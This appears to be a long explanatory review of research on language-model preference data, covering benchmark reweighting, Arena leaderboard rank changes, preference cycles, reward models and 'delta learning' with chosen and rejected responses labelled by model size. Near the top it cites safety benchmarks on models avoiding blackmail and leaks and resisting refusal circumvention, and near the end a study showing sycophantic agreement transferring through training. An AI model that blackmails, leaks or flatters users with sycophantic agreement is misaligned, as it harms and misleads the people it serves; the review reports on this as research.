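Small samples of models can easily mislead. Two of Wang and colleagues' safety benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other in the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. They calculated that a quarter of random groups of seven would show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Studies of six models, or of one family, are weak evidence for a general rule about capability and safety.

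The developer mattered more than capability. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that differences between developers had an effect size of 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting attempts to get round refusals, where 1 would mean that the developer explained all the variation. For capability, the squared correlations are only about 0.03 and 0.12. These figures are rough because each developer contributed just a few models, but an unfamiliar model's developer is probably a better guide to how safely it behaves than its ability score.

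## How well ability scores predict what people prefer

Most benchmark questions have a right answer, but someone choosing between two chatbots may also care whether a reply is short, friendly or easy to read. A model that reasons better isn't necessarily better at those things. How well ability predicts preference depends heavily on the models being compared and whose preferences count.

### Predicting preferences from benchmark answers

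In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a preference ranking of models from their benchmark answers. They started with 4,576 models from a public leaderboard and kept 4,364 that had complete results on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. The preference ranking came from each model's replies to a sixth benchmark, IFEval, which has 541 prompts with precise instructions. Reward models scored these replies for helpfulness or honesty.

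A plain benchmark average gives every question the same weight. Their method, BenchAlign, learns a separate weight w_m for each question m, so model i's score is

s_i = Σ_m w_m x_im

where x_im is 1 if the model passed the question and 0 if it failed. For every pair in which model i ranks above model j by preference, the fit tries to make log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))) small. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths built from benchmark answers. Weights can be negative, so passing some questions lowers a model's score.

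In the hardest test, they learned the weights from smaller models and used them to rank 142 models with more than 70 billion parameters. They also tested on held-out random samples of models of all sizes. The table gives the share of model pairs ranked in the right order. "Best single task" is the benchmark task, out of 52, whose ranking best matched the preferences.

| Models ranked | Preference (reward model) | Plain average | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
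|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70 billion | Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 54% | 68% | 78% |
| Above 70 billion | Helpfulness (GPT2) | 48% | 62% | 62% |
| Above 70 billion | Honesty (ArmoRM) | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| Above 70 billion | Honesty (DPA) | 57% | 68% | 75% |
| Random 10% | Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 68% | 70% | 86% |
| Random 10% | Helpfulness (GPT2) | 59% | 63% | 81% |

For the largest models, the plain average predicted helpfulness poorly. Its rank correlation with ArmoRM's helpfulness scores was 0.15, compared with 0.71 for the reweighted questions. The benchmark answers therefore contain a lot of information about preferences that equal weighting loses.

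Choosing benchmark questions more carefully did little to improve how well ability scores predict preference. Gutierrez and colleagues tried two methods that draw on item response theory to pick the most informative questions. The methods ordered 56% and 54% of the largest models correctly for helpfulness, as scored by ArmoRM, about the same as the plain average. This makes sense because the methods pick questions that predict the benchmark total, and the total itself predicts helpfulness poorly.

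The plain average did much better in a wide pool. It ordered 68% of pairs correctly in the random 10% sample and 72% (a rank correlation of 0.61) in a 2% sample. A wide pool contains many pairs in which one model is far more capable than the other, and people usually prefer a capable model to one that can barely follow a request.

A narrow range of ability among the largest models probably explains only part of the drop from 68% to 54%. By the formula for random pairs, 68% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. For range alone to lower the figure to 54%, the average scores of the largest models would have to vary only about a fifth as much as those of the whole pool. The average also reached only 58% for the 845 models above 13 billion parameters, a much broader group. Another likely cause is that the leaderboard includes models without instruction tuning, which can do well on exam questions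 and still write poor replies.

### A different score for each preference

BenchAlign still gives each model one score, but it depends on which preference the weights are meant to predict. Two models can therefore switch ranks even if their answers stay the same, as they can when the mix of questions changes.

Weights learned for a preference on small models can also fail on large ones. When Gutierrez and colleagues learned weights for verbosity from smaller models, the weights correctly ordered only 48% of pairs of models above 70 billion parameters, compared with 54% for the plain average and 64% for the best single task. In the random 10% sample, the weights reached 77%. Perhaps the skills that go with long replies differ between small and large models.

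Reward models can disagree even when they all judge which reply is better in general. In another experiment, four reward models trained on the same three preference datasets scored language models' replies to mathematics problems. For language models with more than 30 billion parameters, the plain benchmark average agreed with the four reward models on 43%, 62%, 48% and 57% of pairs. With the first reward model, the language model with the lower average got the higher score more often than not. The first two reward models were a smaller and a larger version of the same design, so the choice of reward model can matter as much as the choice of benchmark.

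The weights are also hard to interpret. Gutierrez and colleagues tried to reproduce a ranking of models by physics score using questions from six other tasks, of which only geometry had much to do with physics. Some of the highest weights went to a story about a missing gradebook and a request for a rap without certain words, while several geometry questions got a weight of zero. The method finds questions that happen to separate the right models, which is fine for prediction, but the weights explain little about why people prefer a model.

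These results have serious limits. No person compared the models' replies. The reward models only approximate preferences, and the honesty data came from GPT-4's ratings. IFEval's prompts are also unrepresentative of what people ask chatbots. The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well, and anyone who already has a reliable preference ranking of that many models may not need a benchmark to produce another. Selected groups of 20 or fewer models were usually enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues found those groups by checking which ones gave the best results, and could not pick them in advance by model family or generation.

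### How far ranks move on Arena

A single scale looks considerably better when tested on votes from real users. Arena's overall text leaderboard for November 22, 2026 ranks 427 models from 9.24 million votes, and its leaderboard for software and IT prompts ranks the same models from 3.09 million. Across 315 models with a listed rank on both, the median change is seven places and the mean is ten. The two sets of ranks correlate at about 0.99, so only about one in 20 random pairs of models changes order.

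That is strong support for using one ranking when the models differ widely. However, about a third of the overall votes are themselves on software prompts, so the two lists would agree to some extent in any case. The pool also runs from LLaMA 13B, released in 2023, to the newest models from Google and Anthropic, and nearly any test would separate those. Some models move much further than the average:

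| Model | Overall rank | Software rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 10 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 132 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 96 | 135 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Instant) | 121 | 82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 244 | 291 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 305 | 261 |

The changes in rank are partly systematic. The 315 models include 14 Gemini models from versions 1.5 to 3, and all 14 rank lower on software prompts than overall, typically by about 20 places. A developer's models seem to share a profile of strengths and weaknesses, much as Epoch AI found with Claude on benchmarks. The rankings also differ at the top, where most buyers look, and four of the top 15 models overall are not in the top 15 for software.

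Model size is an unreliable guide to these ranks. Gemma 3 4B ranks one place above Qwen2.5-72B overall, although the Qwen model has 18 times as many parameters. On software prompts, the Qwen model ranks 33 places above Gemma. If someone labelled the larger model's reply as better, users' preferences would give that label some support on software prompts but none on the overall list.

Models with higher benchmark ability also don't always rank higher on Arena. The two models that Epoch AI used to fix its scale are in the expected order, with GPT-5 (High) 113th overall and the better-placed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 204th. But a March 2025 version of GPT-4o is 101st, ahead of GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is much better at mathematics and coding. Many everyday requests don't require that extra ability, and users may have liked how GPT-4o wrote.

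Small differences in rating only weakly predict single votes. On Arena's scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, has 1,527 points and the 15th-ranked model has 1,493, so the leader should win only about 55% of contests between them. It should win about 78% against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points.

The gaps between models also vary by subject. MiMo-V2.6-Pro trails Gemini 4 Carbon by 46 points overall but only 20 on software, and it costs about a tenth as much per token. A company that wants a coding assistant could reasonably choose it despite the large overall gap.

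### A leaderboard for each prompt

Software is still a broad category. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) goes as far as possible in the other direction and produces a separate ranking for every prompt. It trains a language model to read a prompt z and output a strength for each competing model, with

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(θ_A(z) − θ_B(z)).

An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which the strengths don't depend on z. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the method behind Arena's rankings, defines each model's true score relative to a population of comparisons, so the score depends on the mix of prompts and voters.

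If models have different strengths, a separate ranking for each prompt can predict votes better than one average ranking. But these rankings are harder to estimate because almost no prompt has enough votes of its own. The trained model has to infer from similar prompts which models will do well, and it may be wrong about an unusual request, so the overall ranking could be more reliable for rare subjects.

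### Different reasons for preferring a reply

Two users can send the same prompt and want different things. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to work out why people voted as they did in 18,319 English contests from an early set of Arena data. For each contest, they showed GPT-4o the prompt, both replies and the winner, and asked it for the likely reasons for the vote. This gave 4,469 differently worded preferences, which they merged into 230 categories. The 21 categories that each applied to at least 1% of contests together covered more than 89% of the original preferences.

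The reasons GPT-4o gave most often for a reply winning were clarity (48% of contests), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%). Most contests had two reasons. The mix varied by subject. For example, humour and engagement hardly mattered for computer science questions but mattered more for the arts. Fifty human raters who, like GPT-4o, knew which reply had won selected its reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time.

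Vodrahalli and colleagues then ranked the models separately on the contests assigned to each preference:

| Preference | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contests | GPT-4 | A Claude model | A Claude model |
| Conciseness | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca 13B | GPT-4 |
| Humour | GPT-4 | A Claude model | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Diversity of views and options | A Claude model | PaLM 2 | A Claude model |

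GPT-4 ranked first overall but third on conciseness, behind GPT-3.5 and Alpaca 13B. Alpaca 13B is a weak early model that now ranks 416th of 427 on Arena's overall list, so a user who mainly wanted short answers might have been happier with a much less capable model than GPT-4. PaLM 2 ranked sixth overall, but 14th on conciseness and second on diversity.

These rankings probably exaggerate the differences, because GPT-4o knew the winner when it assigned the reasons. It would more often choose thoroughness as the reason when a long reply beat a short one, and conciseness when the short one won. A wordy model will therefore lose most of the contests labelled "concise", even if people who like brevity sometimes choose it for its accuracy. The rarer preferences also have little data. Humour accounts for only about 250 contests, spread over many models.

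Training gives better evidence that the preferences are distinct. Vodrahalli and colleagues used DPO to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on each preference's pairs separately. Training significantly strengthened the intended trait for nearly 40% of the preferences. The conciseness pairs made replies about 60% shorter. But the clarity pairs made one model less clear, and the instruction-following pairs made the other worse at following instructions, so training on pairs labelled with a preference does not always teach it.

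### When preferences go round in a circle

If people prefer reply A to B and B to C, a single scale implies that they should prefer A to C. Groups of people can break this rule even when each person is consistent. Suppose a third of readers belong to each of these groups:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short reply | Detailed reply | Funny reply |
| 2 | Detailed reply | Funny reply | Short reply |
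| 3 | Funny reply | Short reply | Detailed reply |

Two thirds of readers prefer the short reply to the detailed one, two thirds prefer the detailed one to the funny one, and two thirds prefer the funny one to the short one. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same strength, so it predicts 50% for every pair and captures none of these preferences.

AI judges often produce such cycles. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o compare ten replies to each question in pairs. Its verdicts contained at least one cycle for 64% of HumanEval coding questions and 38% of MATH questions.

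The share of questions with a cycle makes the judge look less consistent than it is. Ten replies make 45 pairs, and one wrong verdict between replies that aren't neighbours in the true order is enough to create a cycle. If errors were random and equally common on all pairs, an error rate of about 3% would put a cycle in 64% of the questions. Ties can also create cycles. If four of the ten replies were equally good and the judge picked between them by coin toss, there would be a cycle among those four 62.5% of the time. Since all ten replies came from the same model, near-ties must have been common.

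Hu and colleagues treat the cycles as noise. They combine the verdicts, remove the cycles by deleting a set of conflicting verdicts with as little total weight as possible, and rank the replies by what remains. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, this raised the average quality of the selected replies over five benchmarks from 53.1 to 55.0, and the HumanEval score from 61.0 to 68.9. The gain suggests that when questions have a right answer, there is usually one sensible order of replies even if the verdicts conflict. Removing the cycle among the three groups of readers would be a mistake, because that cycle contains no errors.

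In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose repeatedly between two jokes, two people in a moral dilemma, two cities by population and two isotopes by half-life. If a noisy chooser has one underlying order and picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. All seven models broke this rule more often than noise can explain on all four tasks, even when the wording of the question and the order of the options stayed the same.

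Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture, in which each choice comes from one of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings. Compared with a single ranking, this improved predictions of unseen choices most on the moral and half-life tasks, and little or not at all on jokes and cities. The effective number of rankings varied from one to almost five.

A mixture of rankings plausibly explains the contradictions, but probably not completely. For eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced only one ranking, although the earlier test had rejected a single ranking in all 28. Something else must be causing the contradictions in those eight, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from errors correlated across items. Several rankings also needn't reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 American cities in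 some of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference in values.

These experiments measure what models choose, so they are only indirect evidence of what people want from a chatbot. They still matter for preference data because AI judges label so much of it. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas, and here the disagreement does seem to be about values. The main ranking, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives over them, so an average of the two would describe neither group well.

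### Reward models and users who want different things

A reward model scores each reply in the context of its prompt, so it can in principle favour a short answer for one user and a detailed one for another. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models do this. For each of 1,097 tasks, AI models wrote four replies that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. AI models then wrote four versions of the prompt, each making a different reply the best fit. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal reply, while a request to explain it at a safety workshop for teenagers suits a chatty one.

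In this design, judging replies by general quality does no better than chance. Each of the four replies is the right choice for one prompt and the wrong choice for the other three. Any fixed ranking of the replies, including one based on the ability of the models that wrote them, therefore gets exactly 50% of the pairs right and picks the best reply 25% of the time.

The best of the 24 reward models and AI judges clearly use the prompt, but the top scores were only 70.0% for choosing the intended reply from a pair and 49.3% for choosing it from four. The best pairwise scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, did better on chat and safety (both about 73%) than on writing (68%) and reasoning (66%). Zhou and Li had checked that the mathematics and coding answers were correct, so the reasoning score measures only how well the model matched the style to the request.

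A much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, did not solve the problem. When asked to rank all four replies at once, it got 69.8% of pairs right, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model. Its rankings were also far less stable. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the reward model kept the same order of replies across all three wordings 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

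Language models wrote both the prompts and the replies, so real users might be easier or harder to satisfy. The test is probably too easy in one respect, because every prompt describes what the user wants. Real users often don't mention that they like short answers. If two users send the same prompt but prefer different replies, a reward model that sees only the prompt and the reply will rank the replies the same way for both users and be wrong for one of them.

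## Labelling preference pairs by which model is stronger

The cheapest way to label a preference pair is to mark the stronger model's response as chosen. The label doesn't depend on the prompt, the reader or the text of either response, so some labels are bound to be wrong. Even so, a model that Geng and colleagues trained on such labels matched a version trained on far more expensive ones.

### The delta learning recipe

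The method is called delta learning because the model learns from the difference, or delta, between two responses. The prompts come from Tülu 3's preference data. For that dataset, a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one the rejected response.

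The new recipe leaves out both the large models and the judge:

1. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves about 265,000.
2. Have one small model answer every prompt, and mark all its answers as chosen.
3. Have the next-smallest model in the same family answer the same prompts, and mark all its answers as rejected.
4. Run DPO on these pairs.

Generating the data takes about 6% of the original computation when a 3-billion-parameter model writes the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues tried three pairs of small models on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before any preference training. The table gives averages over the same 11 benchmarks as before.

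| Training data | Chosen model's average | Rejected model's average | Tülu's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original judged data | | | 63.0 |

The lead of 0.4 points over the judged data is too small to mean much. Geng and colleagues' top result is the best of five random seeds, following the Tülu team's practice of picking the best run. Even a tie is surprising, though, because GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses 4.44 out of 5 on average and Qwen 3B's only 3.98.

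About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare responses. Tülu's score on it rose from 12.2 to 36.1. The average of the other ten benchmarks still rose by more than 4 points. Tülu can't have made these gains by copying Qwen 3B, because Qwen 3B is far weaker on the reading benchmark DROP, where Tülu's score rose slightly, to 62.0.

In a separate test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of its 3B sibling, so the training data contained no answers better than it could already write. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels swapped lowered the score to 63.2, and training the model only to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The differences are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if the model learns from the contrast between the responses.

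### How many labels are right

GPT-4o re-judged the pairs from Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B and agreed with the size-based label 80.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, this is Qwen 3B's win rate against Qwen 1.5B with GPT-4o as judge, and it corresponds to a gap of about 250 points on Arena's rating scale. Between the first and fifteenth models on Arena's list, labelling the higher-ranked model's response as preferred would be right only about 55% of the time. The 80.5% figure comes from two unevenly matched models, so it shouldn't be applied to other pairs of models.

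GPT-4o's verdicts aren't the same as people's either. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. But replacing the size labels with GPT-4o's, which changed nearly one in five labels, made little difference to Tülu's average score, which was 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the size labels. The version trained on GPT-4o's labels did better on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) and wrote responses about 200 characters longer, which AlpacaEval 2 penalises.

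Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked size labels against known correct answers instead of a judge. They used three pairs of models on school mathematics problems and four pairs on questions that require searching for information. Exactly one response matched the correct answer in only 18% to 24% of the response pairs. In those pairs, the larger model's response was correct 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search questions, but only 66.3% to 66.8% of the time on mathematics. The responses in the other pairs may still differ in reasoning quality, which this check can't detect.

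Training Qwen3-8B on the mathematics pairs still helped. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 73.3 with labels from two Llama models, 74.7 with two Qwen models and 77.2 with two DeepSeek-R1 models. The share of correct labels was almost identical for the three pairs of models, so it can't explain why the largest gain was nearly six times the smallest.

### Which pairs of models work

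To find out what does matter, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always supplied the chosen responses. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale, which gave an average quality gap for each pairing.

Tülu's performance after training rose with this gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend, even though a judge had labelled it. This suggests that the judged data and the best size-labelled data worked equally well because both had gaps larger than that.

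The gap between the two models in a pair doesn't fully determine how much the trained model gains. In the table above, the two Qwen pairs have nearly equal gaps in benchmark average (11.5 and 11.7 points), but Tülu gained 2.1 points from one and 6.2 from the other. Geng and colleagues suspect that Qwen 1.5B is too far below Tülu to write useful chosen responses. But once the chosen model is about as good as the one in training, a better one adds little. DPO with Qwen 3B's responses as chosen even beat plain imitation of Qwen 72B's responses, perhaps partly because Tülu had already learned all it could from imitating strong models.

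Two of the 21 pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left Tülu worse than it was before training. During training, Tülu became less likely to write both the chosen and the rejected responses. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it can improve while both fall. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than the model's own, training pushes it away from good behaviour. That is probably part of the explanation. However, 32B over 14B did not make Tülu worse, even though its rejected responses came from the same 14B model.

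A sizeable gap isn't always enough, even between small models. Sun and colleagues found that labels from the 7B and 3B versions of ZeroSearch, a family of search models, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on one search benchmark by 1.3 points.

Still, the recipe mostly uses two models that are far apart on a leaderboard, and a single ability score ranks such models more reliably than it ranks close neighbours.

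### Why training can survive wrong labels

Geng and colleagues proved that a learner can improve from partly wrong labels in a much simpler setting. Each item is a list x of d random numbers, and its correct answer is yes or no depending on the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers. The correct weights are θ*. A student and two teachers have weights of their own and answer in the same way. If α is the cosine of the angle between a model's weights and θ*, then

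accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(α)/π

This formula also gives the chance that two models keep their order from one measure to another, because the geometry is the same. A student that is right 80% of the time has a cosine of α_0 = 0.81, and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time have cosines of α_c = 0.59 and α_r = 0.31.

The better teacher's answer y_c is always the chosen one and the worse teacher's answer y_r the rejected one. The loss is a stripped-down relative of DPO's:

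loss = −[ log P(y_c | x) − log P(y_r | x) ]

Each training step adds a multiple of (y_c − y_r) x to the student's weights, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so the weights don't change when the teachers agree. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, they agree on about 56 items in 100. Only the better teacher is right on 27, and only the worse teacher is right on 17. So 17 of the 44 labels that affect the student, or 39%, are wrong.

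The average step points in the direction θ_c − θ_r, with both teachers' weights scaled to length 1. Each teacher's weights consist of a part along θ* and an error e at right angles to it, so

θ_c − θ_r = (α_c − α_r) θ* + (e_c − e_r)

The first term points towards the correct weights whenever the chosen teacher is the better of the two, even if both are worse than the student. The second term does harm if it adds to errors that the student already has. The student starts to improve when

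(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · ⟨e_0, e_c − e_r⟩

where e_0 is the student's error and the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. This sum is positive when the better teacher's error overlaps with the student's more than the worse teacher's error does.

Random errors in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for the accuracies above, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs will help the student if the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. Halving α_c − α_r roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed. A better student is also harder to help, because 1 − α_0² shrinks as α_0 approaches 1.

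The theorem guarantees an improvement, but the improvement can be tiny. In this example, with unrelated errors and training stopped at the best moment, the student's accuracy rises only from 80.0% to 80.2%. If training continued indefinitely, the student's weights would eventually point along θ_c − θ_r, and its accuracy would fall to 57%. The theorem makes it less surprising that wrong labels are tolerable, but it doesn't explain how Tülu gained six points.

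One reason to take both models from the same family is that errors they share cancel in e_c − e_r and so never reach the student. Errors that only the larger model makes remain, and they are a problem if the student is prone to them too.

The proof also assumes a single target, θ*. Suppose mathematics and personal letters have different correct weights, and the larger teacher is closer to the correct ones for mathematics but further from those for letters. Then α_c − α_r is positive for mathematics and negative for letters, and a step that improves the student's mathematics will tend to make its letters worse. More data wouldn't help, because the error is in the step's average direction.

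A strong general factor makes this less of a worry, because a model that is better overall will then usually be better in each domain. Qwen 3B beat Qwen 1.5B on all 11 benchmarks, which may be one reason the pair worked so well. But no general factor covers everything people want from a model, and Qwen 3B is worse than Qwen 1.5B at resisting prompts designed to get around refusals.

### The gap between models and the gap within a pair

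A ranking treats every pair of responses from the same two models alike, though the responses may differ greatly on one prompt and hardly at all on another. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the generator-level delta, the difference in ability between the models, from the sample-level delta, the difference in quality between two particular responses. They trained Nemotron-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on solutions to 16,500 mathematics problems.

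Labelling pairs by model size worked well in this setting. Training Nemotron-8B on pairs from two small models, with s1-7B's solutions preferred over s1-3B's, improved its mathematics about as much as training on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. In the DeepSeek-R1 pairs, a checker had confirmed that the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and tried six models of increasing ability as the source of chosen ones. Scores on mathematics hardly changed, but scores on science and coding, which weren't in the training data, rose steadily. An AI judge rated the responses on five qualities, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses widened on all of them. For step coherence, which measures whether each step follows from the last, the average gap grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a five-point scale.

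They credit the wider gaps for the gains in science and coding. This may be right, but because the rejected model stayed the same, the chosen responses also got better in absolute terms, which could explain the gains too. Varying the rejected model while keeping the chosen one fixed would have helped separate the two explanations.

In their next experiment, Nemotron-4B wrote all the solutions, and the pairs covered every combination of right and wrong answers to the same 3,500 problems. Training on each of the four combinations raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual choice of right over wrong did best, but the score rose even when wrong solutions were chosen over right ones.

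Lee and colleagues infer that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when both solutions come from the same model and both are right, there is no obvious reason for the chosen one to be better reasoned. Lee and colleagues also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which tends to raise every result slightly above the starting point. A control with randomly assigned labels would show how much of the gain depends on the labels.

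Finally, they picked the pairs with the largest gaps in the judge's ratings from a set generated by s1-32B and s1-3B. Training on the top 5,000 pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and on hard mathematics problems the results were within 0.65 points of the full set's 60%. Selecting by step coherence was the most reliable. However, they didn't compare the selected pairs with 5,000 random ones, so it isn't clear how much the selection contributed. Selecting pairs this way also requires a judge to rate every response first, which is the main work that size labels avoid.

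### Combining labels from different sources

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used delta learning on a larger scale. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data as well as the models. For the version that reasons at length, the researchers used two models far apart in ability. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses to 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

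| | Average of 10 benchmarks | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Precise instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 62.3 |
| Olmo before this training | 70.3 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
| Olmo after imitating the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 76.0 |
| Olmo after delta learning | 72.9 | 66.3 | 75.2 |

Imitating Qwen3 32B hurt Olmo, even though Qwen3 32B is much stronger, while learning from the contrast between Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B helped. But the last column shows that training on their pairs made Olmo worse at following precise instructions, even though Qwen3 32B is 25 points better at this than Qwen3 0.6B. A correct ranking of the two generators in a domain therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model will improve there.

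The gain remained after a further round of reinforcement learning. A model that had first gone through delta learning averaged 74.1, compared with 71.9 for one that had not. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run.

For the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, Ettinger and colleagues combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by a judge. They first tried to update the judged data with a better judge (GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o) and responses from newer models. The new data was no better than the preference data for the previous Olmo, and sometimes worse. They suspect that nearly all the new responses were good, so the chosen and rejected ones differed too little.

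They solved this by making the rejected responses worse. They always included some responses from weak models among those the judge rated, and used the lowest-rated response as the rejected one. With that change, the judged pairs and the size-labelled pairs each added something to the other. This would make sense if a single pair of models keeps producing the same kinds of contrast, while a varied pool of models provides others. They also limited the length difference within conversational pairs to 100 tokens (short pieces of text), because both the judge and the size rule favoured long responses.

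Pooling size labels from several model families can hurt performance. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three of their mathematics datasets together, it averaged 74.9, compared with 77.2 for the best dataset alone. Training a separate set of small weight adjustments on each dataset and then merging them raised the average to 79.3. The merging method mattered, since simply averaging the adjustments reached only 76.5.

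More pairs don't always help either. Ettinger and colleagues found that performance doesn't rise steadily with the amount of preference data, so they tuned the number of pairs like any other training setting. Geng and colleagues likewise got slightly better results from part of their data than from all 265,000 pairs. Similarly, a student in the theorem picks up its teachers' errors if it trains for too long, but real models could also get worse for other reasons.

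### Using the score to set the size of a preference

A score can also contribute to preference data without determining which response is better. *Arena as Offline Reward* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that generate images. People still choose between two images, and the models' scores only affect how strongly training separates the two images.

They treat each choice in a dataset as a contest between the two models that made the images, much as Arena does, and estimate an average ability μ and a spread σ for each model. The quality of a single image is then a random draw from its model's bell curve. Given that people preferred the image from model w to the one from model l, the expected difference in quality is

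gap = m + s · φ(m/s) / Φ(m/s), with m = μ_w − μ_l and s = √(σ_w² + σ_l²)

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ(t) is the area below t. The gap is always positive, so the scores never overrule a person's choice. In one of their examples, the winning model is 4.8 points stronger and the gap is 4.8. In another, the winner is 3.6 points weaker and the gap is only 0.32. During training, a multiple of this gap is subtracted inside the σ of the DPO loss, so the model must favour the chosen image by a wider margin when the gap is large.

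On a standard set of prompts, the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored −0.05 on ImageReward, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image. It scored 0.17 after ordinary DPO and 0.69 with the new method. But it reached 0.65 with the same margin for every pair and no ability scores. Li and colleagues describe the benefit of a uniform margin as limited, yet on this measure it accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement over ordinary DPO. Using ability scores improved results slightly more, both on ImageReward and on the other automatic measures.

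The estimated spreads look too narrow. In the example where the weaker model won, the method's own bell curves put the chance of that result at about one in 1,000. Assigning small gaps to surprising results is sensible if most surprises are mistakes by the person choosing, but less so if the weaker model has a real speciality. A model that ranks low overall but draws excellent portraits would win many portrait contests, and the method would treat nearly all of those wins as narrow.

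## What a stronger-model label teaches besides quality

When one model writes every chosen response in a dataset and another writes every rejected one, the label shows which model wrote each response. A model trained on these pairs can learn any systematic difference between the two models' responses, even if it is unrelated to quality.

It is possible to work out what perfect training would learn. Call the two generators C (chosen) and R (rejected), and let p_C(y | x) and p_R(y | x) be their probabilities of writing response y to prompt x. Suppose someone sees both responses without labels and has to say which one C wrote. By Bayes' rule,

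P(C wrote y_1) = σ( log[ p_C(y_1 | x) / p_R(y_1 | x) ] − log[ p_C(y_2 | x) / p_R(y_2 | x) ] )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log(p_C / p_R) as the reward. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out that this is the reward that best explains the labels. DPO's own reward is β log(π / π_ref). Setting the two equal gives the model that DPO would reach with unlimited data and training:

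π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [ p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x) ]^(1/β)

Quality matters here only to the extent that C is more likely than R to write good responses. Suppose C uses bullet points in 40% of its responses and R in 20%, and they otherwise don't differ. The student, which is the model being trained, starts at 30%. With β = 1, training doubles the weight of responses with bullet points and multiplies the weight of the others by 0.75. The student ends up using bullet points in 53% of its responses, more than either C or R. Real training stops short of this optimum, but it can overshoot in the same way. In one case, training on pairs of responses with three and two bold headings led a model to write 81 headings.

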